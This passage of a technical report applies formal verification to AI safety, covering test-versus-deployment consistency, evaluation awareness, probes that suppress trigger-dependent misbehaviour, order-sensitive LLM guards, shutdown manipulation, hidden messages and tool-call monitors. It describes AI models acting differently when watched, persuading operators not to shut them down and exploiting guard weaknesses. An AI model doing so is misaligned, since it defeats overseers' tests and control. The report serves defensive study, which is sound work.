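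A later paper, *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, applies the method to networks built from logic gates, which a solver for Boolean formulas can handle. TwoSafe, the tool in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), extends the method to networks ten times as large as earlier techniques could verify. Its requirement is weaker than that of Athavale and colleagues because it ignores cases where a small change to the input leads to a different answer with low confidence.

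Other methods certify one person at a time. *NNV3* (2026) reports fairness results on the same census income data. When only the sensitive attribute could change, the tool certified between 87 and 89 percent of the sampled people, in less than a second each. The share fell when the other attributes could change too, and fell further as larger changes to them were allowed. Each certificate is local, so it does not show whether someone outside the sample would get a different decision. The tool does not yet handle group fairness.

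Checking answers one at a time can also give a global guarantee if a developer first proves a limit on how fast the scores can change. In the loan example, the difference z between the two scores changes by at most 2 for every $1,000 of income. If |z| is above 2 for some applicant, nobody whose income is within $1,000 of theirs can get a different decision. The limit is a requirement on pairs of runs, but once the developer has proved it, a monitor can check each answer separately and flag any with |z| of 2 or less. This is much more practical than comparing every new run with all earlier ones.

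The guarantee then depends on the code that performs the check. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier certifiers could wrongly certify an answer, and that an attacker could exploit this. Some of these certifiers calculated the limit with an approximation that can be too low. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier and proved its code correct.

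The two runs can also come from different networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists equivalence as a standard requirement, meaning that two networks must give similar outputs for the same input. A developer might use it to check that a smaller version of a network can replace the original. Language models are far larger than the networks in these studies, so developers test them instead of verifying them.

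### The same behaviour under test and in deployment

Tests are useful only if a model behaves in deployment as it did when somebody tested it. For the office assistant, let the cue be whatever indicates that a run is a test or a real deployment. It might be a line in the instructions, an invented company name or an unusually tidy mailbox. Let "public" stand for all the other inputs, including the random numbers. The requirement is noninterference with the cue as the protected input, and it has the same form as R3:

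∀π. ∀π′. (action_π = action_π′) W (public_π ≠ public_π′)

Like R3, this is a 2-safety requirement. If the assistant asks for approval in a test but sends the mail without approval on the same inputs in deployment, the two logs together show the violation.

Test logs contain only one run from every such pair. An assistant that always asks for approval and one that asks only when a cue indicates a test produce identical logs in every test, so even a complete set of tests could not distinguish them. More tests reduce the usual uncertainty about rare failures, but not the uncertainty about which of the two assistants is being tested. To check for this difference, an operator can replay the inputs of a real run with a test cue. If the actions differ although the random numbers are the same, the assistant violates the requirement. For an agent, the operator also has to reproduce every reply from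 other people and programs up to the point of comparison.

Another approach is to make the tests look like deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried this with four models from 2025. They recorded how the institute's staff used a coding agent, had a simulator recreate the same tasks, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. On these ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62 percent of the time and most did worse than chance. The most important tasks gave a model an opportunity to undermine safety research, and on these the models still rated the simulated transcripts as more test-like than real transcripts.

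Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from cues in the task itself. If the same tasks occur in deployment, a model that suspects a test because of the task will suspect one in deployment too, so the test remains representative. The formula handles such cases correctly because the task is a public input and the requirement compares only runs with the same task. But some high-stakes tasks probably do not occur in deployment yet, so there is no deployment run to compare with the test.

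A model that recognizes a test violates the requirement only if that recognition changes what it does. One of the four models, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the models. They caution that a model might misbehave only when confident that nobody will catch it, or might wait for some other trigger.

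### Acceptable in both settings

An owner ultimately wants the assistant to behave acceptably in both tests and deployment. Consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee this, because an assistant can behave equally badly in both.

| Assistant | Same in both | Acceptable in both |
|---|---|---|
| always asks for approval | yes | yes |
| never asks for approval | yes | no |
| asks for approval only under test | no | no |
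| always asks for approval, but adds "test" to the subject line under test | no | yes |

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates the difference with two AI gardeners whose owners want natural gardens of native plants. One has a mistaken idea of beauty and plants imported tulips in hexagons whether or not anyone is watching. The other plants native flowers during inspections and replaces them with plain grass afterwards. Young considers a system consistent if, once we know its goals, its behaviour tells us almost nothing more about whether it is being observed. The first gardener meets this condition, even though its garden is not what its owner wanted.

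If "acceptable" means the assistant follows R1, then "acceptable in both" is a trace property, and a monitor or guard can apply R1 in deployment without knowing how the assistant behaved in tests. Applying R1 this way is better whenever the owner can state the rule precisely and the necessary actions pass through the guard.

Consistency matters for behaviour that only testers can judge, for instance because judging it takes an expert several hours. If an assistant behaves acceptably in a test and its actions do not depend on the cue, it also behaves acceptably in a deployed run with the same public inputs. Testers need both premises, but their tests can establish only the first.

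### Limiting access to the cue

A program can replace the reason for an appointment with "busy" because the calendar stores the reason in a separate field, but it can't mask the cue that a model is being tested in the same way, because that cue has no field of its own. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports earlier findings that language models could tell tests from deployment well above chance even after researchers had removed explicit markers. Santos-Grueiro therefore tried to make the cue harder to use inside the model.

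His argument begins with a bound. Let I be the amount of information about the cue in everything the model receives. It is 0 if the inputs reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they settle the matter, assuming that both settings are equally likely. Let B be the largest possible loss from an action. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The cue can affect the model's actions only through its inputs, so the actions contain at most the information I about the cue.
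2. The probability of any particular behaviour therefore differs between test and deployment by at most √(2I).
3. No action costs more than B, so the expected losses differ by at most B√(2I).

To keep the difference below a tenth of B, I must be at most 0.005. Even an ideal guesser could then tell tests from deployment at most 55 percent of the time. If the inputs reveal the cue completely, the formula gives a limit above B, which is uninformative.

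The proof relies on two assumptions. The second step holds only if tests and deployment have equal weight. If only one run in a hundred were a test, a cue that revealed with certainty whether a run was a test would give an I of about 0.056 and a limit of 0.33B, although the model could behave entirely differently in the two settings. The third step holds only if the same action has the same cost in both settings. Deleting a file may be harmless in a test and very harmful in deployment, so a model that ignored the cue and always deleted the file would exceed the limit.

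Nobody can calculate I for long interactions, so Santos-Grueiro used a substitute. He trained a small network, called a probe, to detect the cue from the values in the model's last layer. At the same time, he trained the model to perform its task while making the probe fail, gradually increasing the strength of this pressure from 0 to 1. Chance-level accuracy shows only that this probe cannot detect the cue. It does not limit how much information about the cue remains, so the bound does not apply to the trained models.

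He tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three small settings, none of which used a real cue to whether the model was being tested or deployed. The first cue was the user's persona, and the model agreed with a false claim for only one persona. The second was the year in the prompt, and the model wrote insecure code for only one of two years. The third was a debug mode, in which the model disclosed a memorized secret.

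| Misbehaviour | Model | Strength at which it stopped | Could the probe still read the cue then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| false agreement | Qwen | about 1.0 | no |
| false agreement | Llama | about 0.375, but it returned | yes |
| insecure code | Qwen | it never stopped | yes, throughout |
| insecure code | Llama | about 0.56 to 0.75, but it returned | yes |
| disclosure | Qwen | about 0.83 | no |
| disclosure | Llama | about 0.44 to 0.63, but it returned before stopping again | yes, unevenly |

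Only Qwen's disclosure case went as hoped, with the misbehaviour and the probe's success ending together. In Qwen's false-agreement case, the probe was already near chance at a strength of 0.5, but the misbehaviour continued until about 1.0, so the model could evidently still use a cue the probe could not detect. In three of the Llama results, the misbehaviour stopped while the cue remained readable. But for insecure code, one figure caption puts the probe near chance, which conflicts with the paper's text and summary tables.

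These experiments show that the pressure can change behaviour that depends on a cue, but they are weak evidence that it makes a model consistent. Each result comes from using fixed prompts and searching the output for particular strings. Santos-Grueiro also retrained the models at constant strengths to confirm the effects, but for false agreement in Qwen he lists a representative strength of 0.06, far below the level at which the misbehaviour had stopped. He describes the method as making such behaviour harder to learn, without guaranteeing its removal.

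### When the evaluator's verdict depends on irrelevant details

Testers' own verdicts must also be reliable. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) examined benchmarks that record whether an attack on an agent succeeded. They require that a verdict not depend on details unrelated to the agent, the attack or the defence, such as the order in which a program lists the available tools. They call this requirement decision noninterference. If y(c, n) is the verdict on case c when the irrelevant details are n, then y(c, n) and y(c, n′) must have the same distribution for all c, n and n′.

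On a server without randomness, the two verdicts must be equal, and Bounite and Iklassov classify the requirement as 2-safety. A tester can check for violations of it far more easily than for violations of consistency in deployment, because the tester controls the details and can run the same case with both values. On a server with randomness, a single changed verdict does not prove a violation. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical runs of two commercial models, 13.8 and 8.1 percent of the verdicts changed, so testers have to compare frequencies over many runs.

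Their main example is Agent Security Bench, in which each of 400 cases gives an agent two legitimate tools and one hostile one. The benchmark passes the tools through a Python data structure whose order depends on a random number, the hash seed. With the seed fixed, repeated runs of seven agents gave identical verdicts. A different seed changed up to 17 percent of an agent's verdicts, but the attacks' overall success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because many changes cancelled out.

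Sorting the tools by name removes this variation but introduces a bias. In the benchmark, the names of hostile tools all begin with a capital letter and those of legitimate tools with a lower-case letter. The sort places capitals before lower-case letters, so the hostile tool always comes first. For one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, 193 attacks succeeded in this order and 118 in the reverse order, so a benchmark's result can be reproducible and still depend heavily on how its tools are named.

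On the same agent, a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result seemed to reduce successful attacks by 4.5 percentage points. But a new seed changed 59 of the 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it. Together, these changes could have moved the comparison against the defence by as much as 103/400, or 25.8 points. Bounite and Iklassov attribute an effect to a defence only if it exceeds this worst case, and they accept that this test will miss small effects that are real.

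Their remedy is for the evaluator to draw a random key, record it, and use it to shuffle the tools separately for each case. The hash seed no longer affects any verdict. The order still matters, but nobody can choose it to suit a preferred result if the evaluator commits to the key before the runs and reveals it with the results. Evaluators can also average over several keys. With six keys for each side of a comparison, a statistical test detected an artificial three-point effect in all 2,000 trials.

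The same problem affects language models that act as guards and decide whether an agent may take a proposed action. Bounite and Iklassov showed seven such models the same evidence on 98 actions in different orders. Six changed their decision on 17 to 91 percent of the actions, and the most stable one on 7 percent. An agent, or whoever assembles its request, could exploit this by choosing a favourable order. When they showed each model three secretly shuffled versions of the evidence and accepted only unanimous decisions, contradictory decisions about the same request fell from between 3 and 47 percent of actions to at most 2 percent. Each decision then took three calls instead of one, and 5 to 65 percent of the actions, depending on the model, ended without a decision, so a person had to decide or the guard had to refuse.

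## The properties proposed for guaranteed-safe AI and the effect of probability, 2014 to 2026

Testers see only a sample of what an agent could do, even if they shuffle their tools and repeat their runs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to cover the remaining runs with proofs about a world model of the agent's surroundings. The guarantee from such a proof depends on the specification. Many proposed specifications contain probabilities, which the 1985 definitions of safety and liveness do not cover.

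### What a specification has to express

In the formal definition, a specification is a function of a policy and a world model. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action, given everything it has observed and done. The function returns a number between 0 and 1. A verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

A policy and a world model together determine which runs are possible and, if the model contains probabilities, how likely they are. The function can therefore depend on single runs, on several runs together or on frequencies, so it can express all of R1 to R4. For R1, it could return 1 if no possible run contains an unapproved outside mail, and 0 otherwise. For R4, it could return the probability of a harmful disclosure within a year, with one in a million as the highest permitted value. Dalrymple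 and colleagues mention that a specification may be a hyperproperty, which a reward function typically cannot express, but they do not sort their proposals into classes.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme based on this approach. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes specifications as statements about the probabilities of different trajectories. A typical certificate would prove that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of B at time t₁ lies within a certain range. Because the end time is fixed, such a property is more like a deadline than an "eventually" requirement.

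Version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), keeps this kind of specification but changes the programme's priorities. ARIA has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof, because AI has advanced faster than the agency expected. ARIA also now considers timely international agreement on such safeguards less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with power grids, medical devices and other physical systems to follow.

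The new thesis does not use the terms "liveness" or "hyperproperty", although its examples fall into different classes. One is a proof that concurrent software preserves its invariants in every order of execution, which is the safety problem Lamport worked on in 1977. Another is a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. If "stable" means that the grid returns to its normal range after a disturbance, the grid must do so either eventually or by a deadline.

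Both theses also propose a limit on the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose the owner misses 5 of every 1,000 appointments without the assistant and 3 with it. The assistant might have caused none of those 3 misses or all of them, because the two rates do not show whether the owner would have missed the same appointments anyway. To find out, the verifier would have to compare two runs in the same circumstances, one with the assistant and one without. Only one of them ever takes place, so even with perfect records of both rates, the verifier has to rely on a causal model for the other.

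### How much data a probability limit needs

A requirement such as "harm by time T has probability at most ε" concerns the distribution over runs. A single run cannot refute it if ε is above zero, as with R4, but if ε is zero, one log that records harm by time T is enough to refute it, since the harm evidently had some chance of happening.

To test R4, let p be the probability that an assistant makes a harmful disclosure within a year. If n assistants work independently for a year, the probability that none of them makes one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, a tester rules out every p for which such a clean record would have had a chance below 5 percent. The largest remaining p satisfies

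(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This formula gives the figure of three million clean assistant-years for R4. If one of the assistants makes a disclosure, the tester needs about 4.7 million assistant-years. The same formula gives an upper limit of three failures per million miles for the self-driving car's million miles without an intervention.

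The runs also have to be independent. Copies of an assistant share a language model, so somebody who finds a way to extract one owner's calendar can probably extract many others. If three million copies fell into a thousand groups whose members always behaved alike, the data would count as only a thousand runs, and the limit would be 0.3 percent.

Safeguards can require less testing if they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, a method from safety engineering that derives the chance of a failure from the chances of its component failures. If two guards each miss at most one improper disclosure in a thousand, and they fail independently, then together they miss at most one in a million. About 3,000 trials per guard without a miss would support the two separate limits. But the argument fails if both guards rely on the same language model and overlook the same trick.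 Testing their independence directly would mean looking for joint failures, which are so rare that it would take the large number of trials the argument was meant to avoid.

### Safety and liveness with probabilities

A developer with a mathematical model can calculate probabilities instead of estimating them from logs. A common model is the Markov chain, which *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) defines as having a finite set of states, an initial state and a probability for each move from one state to another. The probabilities of all moves out of a state add up to one.

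Katoen, Song and Zhang extended safety and liveness to probabilistic systems in *Probably Safe or Live* (2014). They consider the whole tree of possible continuations and their probabilities instead of one run at a time. In their theory, safety properties have only finite counterexamples, and liveness properties have no finite counterexamples. As in the 1985 theorem, every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

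For R4, a finite counterexample can consist of several runs. Suppose a model contains three different runs that end in a disclosure within the year, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 in a million. Each is below the limit, but their total probability is 1.1 in a million, which refutes R4 whatever else the assistant might do. R4 is therefore a safety property of the probabilistic system. It would still be one without the one-year period, because if the probability of ever making a disclosure exceeds one in a million, so does the probability of making one within some finite number of steps.

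By contrast, "the assistant eventually answers this request with a probability of at least 99 percent" is a liveness property, because any finite part of the tree without an answer could still be extended so that every branch contains one.

Katoen and colleagues give a simple way to split formulas of a basic form of PCTL, a temporal logic with limits on probabilities, into their safety and liveness parts. *HyperPCTL* (2018) extends PCTL so that a formula can refer to several starting states at once. This makes it possible to state R3 for an assistant that makes random choices:

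∀s. ∀s′. public(s) = public(s′) → P(Monday from s) = P(Monday from s′),

with the same condition for every other offer. The formula requires the reason for an appointment to leave the probability of each offer unchanged. It rejects the earlier assistant that usually offered Monday for medical appointments and Wednesday for staff meetings, which generalized noninterference accepted.

*HyperPCTL* includes an algorithm that checks such formulas on Markov chains, although the problem becomes hard as the number of quantifiers grows. Statistical model checking uses sampled runs instead. Estimating the difference between two probabilities to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence may require about 19,000 runs for each reason. No number of runs can show that the probabilities are exactly equal, so a tested requirement needs a tolerance.

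Some limits apply to a quantity measured over one run, such as waiting time or total cost. In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç generalized safety and liveness to properties that assign each run a value instead of true or false. They imagined a "ghost monitor" that tracks every value the run could still end up with.

If a colleague has just received an answer after four minutes, the shortest wait in this run is at most four minutes, so the monitor can reject any claim that it is at least five. The shortest wait is a quantitative safety property because the monitor can reject every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" after finitely many observations. The longest wait is co-safe because the monitor can do the same for every false claim of the form "the value is at most v". The monitor can never reject either kind of claim about the average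 wait over an infinite run, because later waits could still bring the average to any value. Henzinger and colleagues prove that every such property is the minimum, run by run, of a safety property and a liveness property.

Their theory also allows a margin of error. Suppose the assistant can spend at most £10 a day, and each day's spending counts half as much as the previous day's. After ten days, all later spending can add at most two pence to the total, so a monitor can calculate the total almost exactly even though the run never ends.

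### A certificate for reaching a goal and avoiding harm

A system meets a reach-avoid requirement if it reaches a goal without entering a harmful state on the way. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate that proves a lower bound on the probability of meeting this requirement over an unlimited time horizon. ARIA lists it in both of its theses among the certificates it wants to use.

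The certificate is a supermartingale, a function V of the state whose value does not rise on average from one step to the next. Suppose, for example, that the assistant has a queue of two open requests. In each step the queue shrinks by one with probability 3/4 and grows by one with probability 1/4. The goal is an empty queue, and the harmful state is a queue of eight, at which the mail server starts to lose requests.

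Let V(n) = 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the queue. The expected value after the next step is

¾ · 2ⁿ⁻¹ + ¼ · 2ⁿ⁺¹ = ⅞ · 2ⁿ.

| Queue n | V(n) | Expected value of V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | 128 | 112 |

The proof then has two parts.

1. Avoiding harm: V starts at 4 and falls on average, so its expected value when the queue becomes empty or full is at most 4. A full queue has the value 2⁸ = 256. If the probability of filling up were above 4/256, that outcome alone would push the expected value above 4. The probability is therefore at most 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.
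2. Reaching the goal: until the queue is empty or full, V falls by at least 0.25 per step on average. It starts at 4 and is never below 1, so the expected number of steps is at most 3/0.25 = 12. The process therefore ends with probability one.

Together, these show that the assistant has at least a 98.4 percent probability of emptying the queue before it fills up. The exact probability of failure is 1 in 820, so the certificate is valid but its bound is loose. The certificate combines the two older proof methods. Keeping V away from 256 corresponds to an invariant, and V's average decrease corresponds to the decreasing measure in a liveness proof, with the probabilities replacing the fairness assumption.

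Real controllers have far more states, often infinitely many, and a suitable V may be impossible to guess. Žikelić and colleagues therefore train a neural network to represent it. Their method can also train the policy from scratch, check an existing policy or adjust one that fails, and they tried it on three reinforcement learning tasks. The training does not have to be trustworthy as long as a separate check establishes the required conditions for every relevant state. Ammann says such certificates are attractive because an AI system does the difficult search and a small trusted program checks the result.

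### The proposals sorted by class

The table applies the definitions to requirements from the literature on guaranteed-safe AI and to some close variants. This report derives the classes itself, because neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor the ARIA theses assign them.

| Requirement | Class | What a monitor can report | What a proof needs | What a mechanism can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system never enters a forbidden state | safety | every violation | an invariant | all of it, if it controls the steps that lead there |
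| Total resource use stays below a cap | safety | every violation | an invariant for the total | all of it, if every use passes through it |
| The system stops by a deadline | safety | every violation | a limit on the remaining steps | all of it, with an outside switch |
| The system eventually stops | liveness | only that it has stopped | a decreasing measure | a deadline, which is stricter |
| The system reaches a goal and avoids harm | neither | harm or success, but not endless delay | an invariant and a decreasing measure, or a supermartingale | avoidance with a shield; the goal only with a controller that can reach it |
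| A good state always stays reachable | hyperliveness | no violation | a way back from every reachable state | a stricter version with a backup controller |
| The system obeys a shutdown command by a deadline | safety | every violation | a limit on the response time | all of it, with an outside switch |
| The system does not influence whether the command comes | 2-safety, if the random choices are recorded | a violation only with a matching second run | a model of the operator and two copies of the system | restrictions on what the system can tell or do to the operator |
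| The system never asserts what it believes to be false | safety, if the trace records beliefs | nothing without access to beliefs | a definition of belief for the system's internal states | nothing reliable without that access |
| Protected information stays secret (R3) | 2-safety | a violation only with a matching second run | two copies of the system | masking, or a separate run for each observer |
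| Harm by time T has probability at most ε | limit on the distribution over runs | statistical evidence from many runs | a probability bound in a world model | a limit relative to a probabilistic model |

Dalrymple and colleagues expect early successes with requirements from the top of the table. Their examples include machines that nobody can log into without valid credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot produce certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. All of these are safety properties, and a manufacturer can build the safeguard into the machine.

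A switch that halts a system can ensure that it stops by a deadline, but not that an assistant answers by one. The switch should be outside the system's control and work without its cooperation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so a system may have to reach a safe state before it stops. That turns a simple safety requirement into a reach-avoid requirement with a deadline, which a switch alone cannot enforce.

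If a specification requires only that a system eventually stops, an operator has no set point at which to intervene. Any mechanism that enforces the requirement has to use a deadline, and will sometimes stop a system that was about to finish. A cap on total resource use is preferable to a cap on the long-run average, because no one can prove from a finite log that a system violated the cap on the average.

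### Reachable states and recoverable states

Suppose an owner wants to be able to restore her calendar at any time. One version of this requirement is that every beginning of a run has some continuation in which the calendar is correct again. Like generalized noninterference, this is a hyperliveness property, so no finite set of logs can refute it. An implementation may also remove the only continuation that restores the calendar.

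This version is also rather weak, and the owner would probably prefer a guarantee that does not depend on luck. An assistant that deletes the calendar may still satisfy this version if, in some continuation, she happens to find an old printout.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by proponents of the approach, describes an arrangement that provides such a guarantee. An advanced controller operates the system, and a simpler backup controller can return it to safety from certain states, called recoverable. Before each step, a program checks whether the system would still be in a recoverable state a short time later. If not, the backup takes over.

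This replaces "some continuation leads back" with "the backup leads back, whatever the surroundings do". Once a developer has proved this for the recoverable states, the advanced controller only has to keep the system in those states. That is a safety property, and a program can check it a few steps ahead. For the calendar, the backup could be a program that restores a daily copy from storage the assistant cannot write to. Deleting an entry would then be recoverable, but emailing the calendar to a stranger would not, so the checking program would have to block the email.

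### Shutdown, honesty and hidden messages

An assistant can satisfy every rule about obeying shutdown commands by persuading its operator never to press the shutdown button. To prevent this, the specification must also require that the assistant not influence whether the operator gives the command.

The requirement is better stated as a declassification policy under which the assistant may influence the operator only through an accurate record of its work. Strict noninterference would prevent the assistant's actions from influencing the shutdown command at all, but an operator should be able to shut the assistant down because it deleted a calendar. To test the policy, a researcher could show operators the same record with and without the assistant's own messages and compare their decisions to see whether the messages had any influence. People do not decide identically every time, so the test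 needs many operators, and the requirement becomes a comparison of probabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a stricter idea, that an AI system should have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. Checking for this requires analyzing the system's goals or how it makes decisions, because an incentive is not an event in a run. A system can have an incentive but never get an opportunity to act on it, or can influence people by accident without having one.

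Honesty raises a similar problem. Two assistants might produce the same messages in all circumstances, although only one believes them. Their sets of observable traces are identical, so no trace property or hyperproperty of those traces can distinguish them. If the trace also records what the assistant believes, honesty becomes an ordinary safety property, which the first lie violates. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that extracting beliefs from a black-box model is hard, and in Santos-Grueiro's experiments a probe sometimes failed to find information that the model was evidently still using.

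Deception also depends on the listener. The essay *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* argues that deception is a property of the agent and its environment together, so evaluating it requires predictions about a complex environment. One reply to the essay objects that whether an AI tries to deceive people matters more than whether it succeeds, and that researchers can study attempts in simple settings. A specification should state whether it forbids trying to deceive people or succeeding. "Never asserts what it believes to be false" refers only to the assistant's beliefs, while "never causes a false belief" also requires a model of its readers.

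Even if a verifier checks every answer, a system could still hide information in its choice among several correct answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes proving that the correct answer is unique. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit. Uniqueness is a relational requirement because it compares answers. Any two acceptable answers to the same question must be equal, so two different ones refute it. The paper also allows a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry, like the limit on how many bits the assistant's offers may reveal. Uniqueness proofs suit tasks such as arithmetic but not writing emails to clients, because very different wordings can be equally correct.

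### World models that allow too much

Nobody can list exactly what may happen in an office or a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a world model to over-approximate reality where feasible, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and possibly more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being precise.

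Let W be the set of runs that can happen in the world and M the set that the model allows. If W ⊆ M, the world refines the model as an implementation refines a specification. A proof about M therefore holds in the world for every trace property and every safety hyperproperty, including R1 and R3. It may not hold for requirements that some run exist. For example, a model might include runs in which an email provider restores a locked account, because nobody knows the provider's policy. A proof that the owner can always regain access could then rely on a run that never happens.

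Liveness proofs also carry over from M to W, but they are often impossible to find. Suppose the developer does not know how long the language model's provider takes to respond, so M allows any delay. M then includes a run in which the provider never responds, which makes R2 false in M even if every real response arrives within a minute. The developer can make a proof possible by assuming that a response always comes, or comes within ten minutes, but this removes runs from M. During a long outage, a run may occur that M no longer includes and the proof does not cover.

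Proofs of R3 can fail for a similar reason. If the model specifies only that the assistant may offer any free slot, two runs with the same public inputs can produce different offers. A developer could treat the choice of slot as an input and require it to be the same in both runs. The proof would then succeed, but it would assume what R3 requires, that the real choice does not depend on the reason for an appointment.

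Limits on probabilities work well with over-approximation if the model allows a set of distributions instead of one. In the queue example, suppose the developer knows only that the probability of growth may vary between steps but is never above 0.3. The function 2ⁿ still falls by at least 5 percent per step on average, the probability of a full queue is at most 1/64, and the expected number of steps is at most 30. If the probability of growth can reach 1/3, the function may no longer fall, and this certificate cannot prove that the queue ever becomes empty.

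The model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most δ in each of n steps, a specification proved for those steps holds in the world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For R4, with one step per minute, a year has 525,600 steps. For the formula to guarantee a limit of one in a million, δ could be at most about two in a trillion, even if the proof left no risk. The formula assumes that every error in the model could cause a violation, so the real risk may be much lower. The formula gives no useful guarantee for an infinite run, because (1 − δ)ⁿ approaches zero for any fixed δ above zero.

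### Doubts about world models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, software could hardly obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In a passage that the proponents quote, he points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance lander covered the internal correctness of its software, not the landing on Mars.

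*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but answers that a model can be sound without being complete, and that a model with uncertainty does not need exact starting conditions. It also points to a defence outside the proof, a monitor that can compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. Such monitoring is possible because "the observations stay within the range the model allows" is a safety property. The monitor may still react too late if the first visible disagreement is the accident.

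The reply is convincing about precision but less so about completeness. No proof inside the model can establish whether W ⊆ M, because that depends on the world. One of the reply's examples is a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. Its developers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players, but the reply concedes that the error from this simplification has no certified limit.

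Biology is a harder case. The reply proposes to establish that a virus cannot infect humans by checking every pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein. This would avoid simulating a whole body but would also reject some useful gene therapies. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological model such proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That figure is rhetorical, but he is right that a cautious model also requires knowledge, because somebody has to know that the listed interactions are the only ones that matter.

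Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to build accurate models of the world. This argument shows at most that such models can exist. The approach also needs models that people can audit, and they acknowledge in the same paper that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to predict human behaviour.

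Another objection is that guarantees may be feasible only for short periods. The proponents reply that a system can run for a limited time and then stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. This makes each proof easier but does not automatically reduce the risk over a year. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the chance of at least one error in a year is about 41 percent, whether the verifier approves the whole year at once or one hour at a time. Short periods help if somebody uses the pauses to find and correct errors in the model.

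The proponents consider the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and better suited to power grids and supply chains. This excludes much of what the office assistant does. A developer could prove R1 with a model of the mail system, but R4 depends on who reads an email and what they do with it.

ARIA's decision to begin with cybersecurity fits these limits, because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a cell's. Ammann cites an American military research programme whose formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Even proofs about software depend on a model of the machine that runs it, and Dalrymple and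 colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

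## Rules checked on a single run of an AI agent, 2025 to 2026

A guard on an agent's tool calls needs a log of what the agent has done, a rule about such logs, and control over the next call. It does not need a model of human biology or of the people who read the agent's emails. Researchers built several such guards in 2025 and 2026, mostly for customer service and computer security. These guards handle rules like R1 (no outside mail without prior approval) well, but rules like R2 (an answer to every request) need a different method, which checks the agent's plan before the agent starts.

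### Tool calls as a trace

The log may need to record facts about the data each tool works on, as well as the tool's name, inputs and output. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that records such facts just before each call. An entry might show that the agent looked up an order, who owned it at that moment, and what the lookup returned.

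*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) counts only the agent's own actions as steps and adds each tool's reply to the entry for the call that produced it. "Next" therefore means the agent's next action, however long the tool takes to reply.

Most of the rules that these guards enforce are safety properties. For example, a shop's agent must identify a customer before it opens an order, and it may send a refund only to certain accounts. Like R1, each rule forbids a call unless some condition already holds. A guard that can only refuse calls can enforce only safety properties, because Schneider's limit applies to it too.

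### One rule in Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a language model plays the customer. The shop's written policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In one test, a customer called Sofia Li wanted to return a digital camera. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy, looked up her order and disclosed the details without first confirming her identity.

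In Agent-C, the developer writes the policy as a formal rule, which the system translates into first-order logic. For customers who identify themselves by email, the rule about order lookups is:

for every step t with tool(t) = get_order_details, there is a step s < t such that

- tool(s) = find_user_id_by_email,
- output(s) is not "user not found",
- output(s) is the owner of the order requested at step t, and that order exists.

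Agent-C applies the rule while the language model is writing its tool call.

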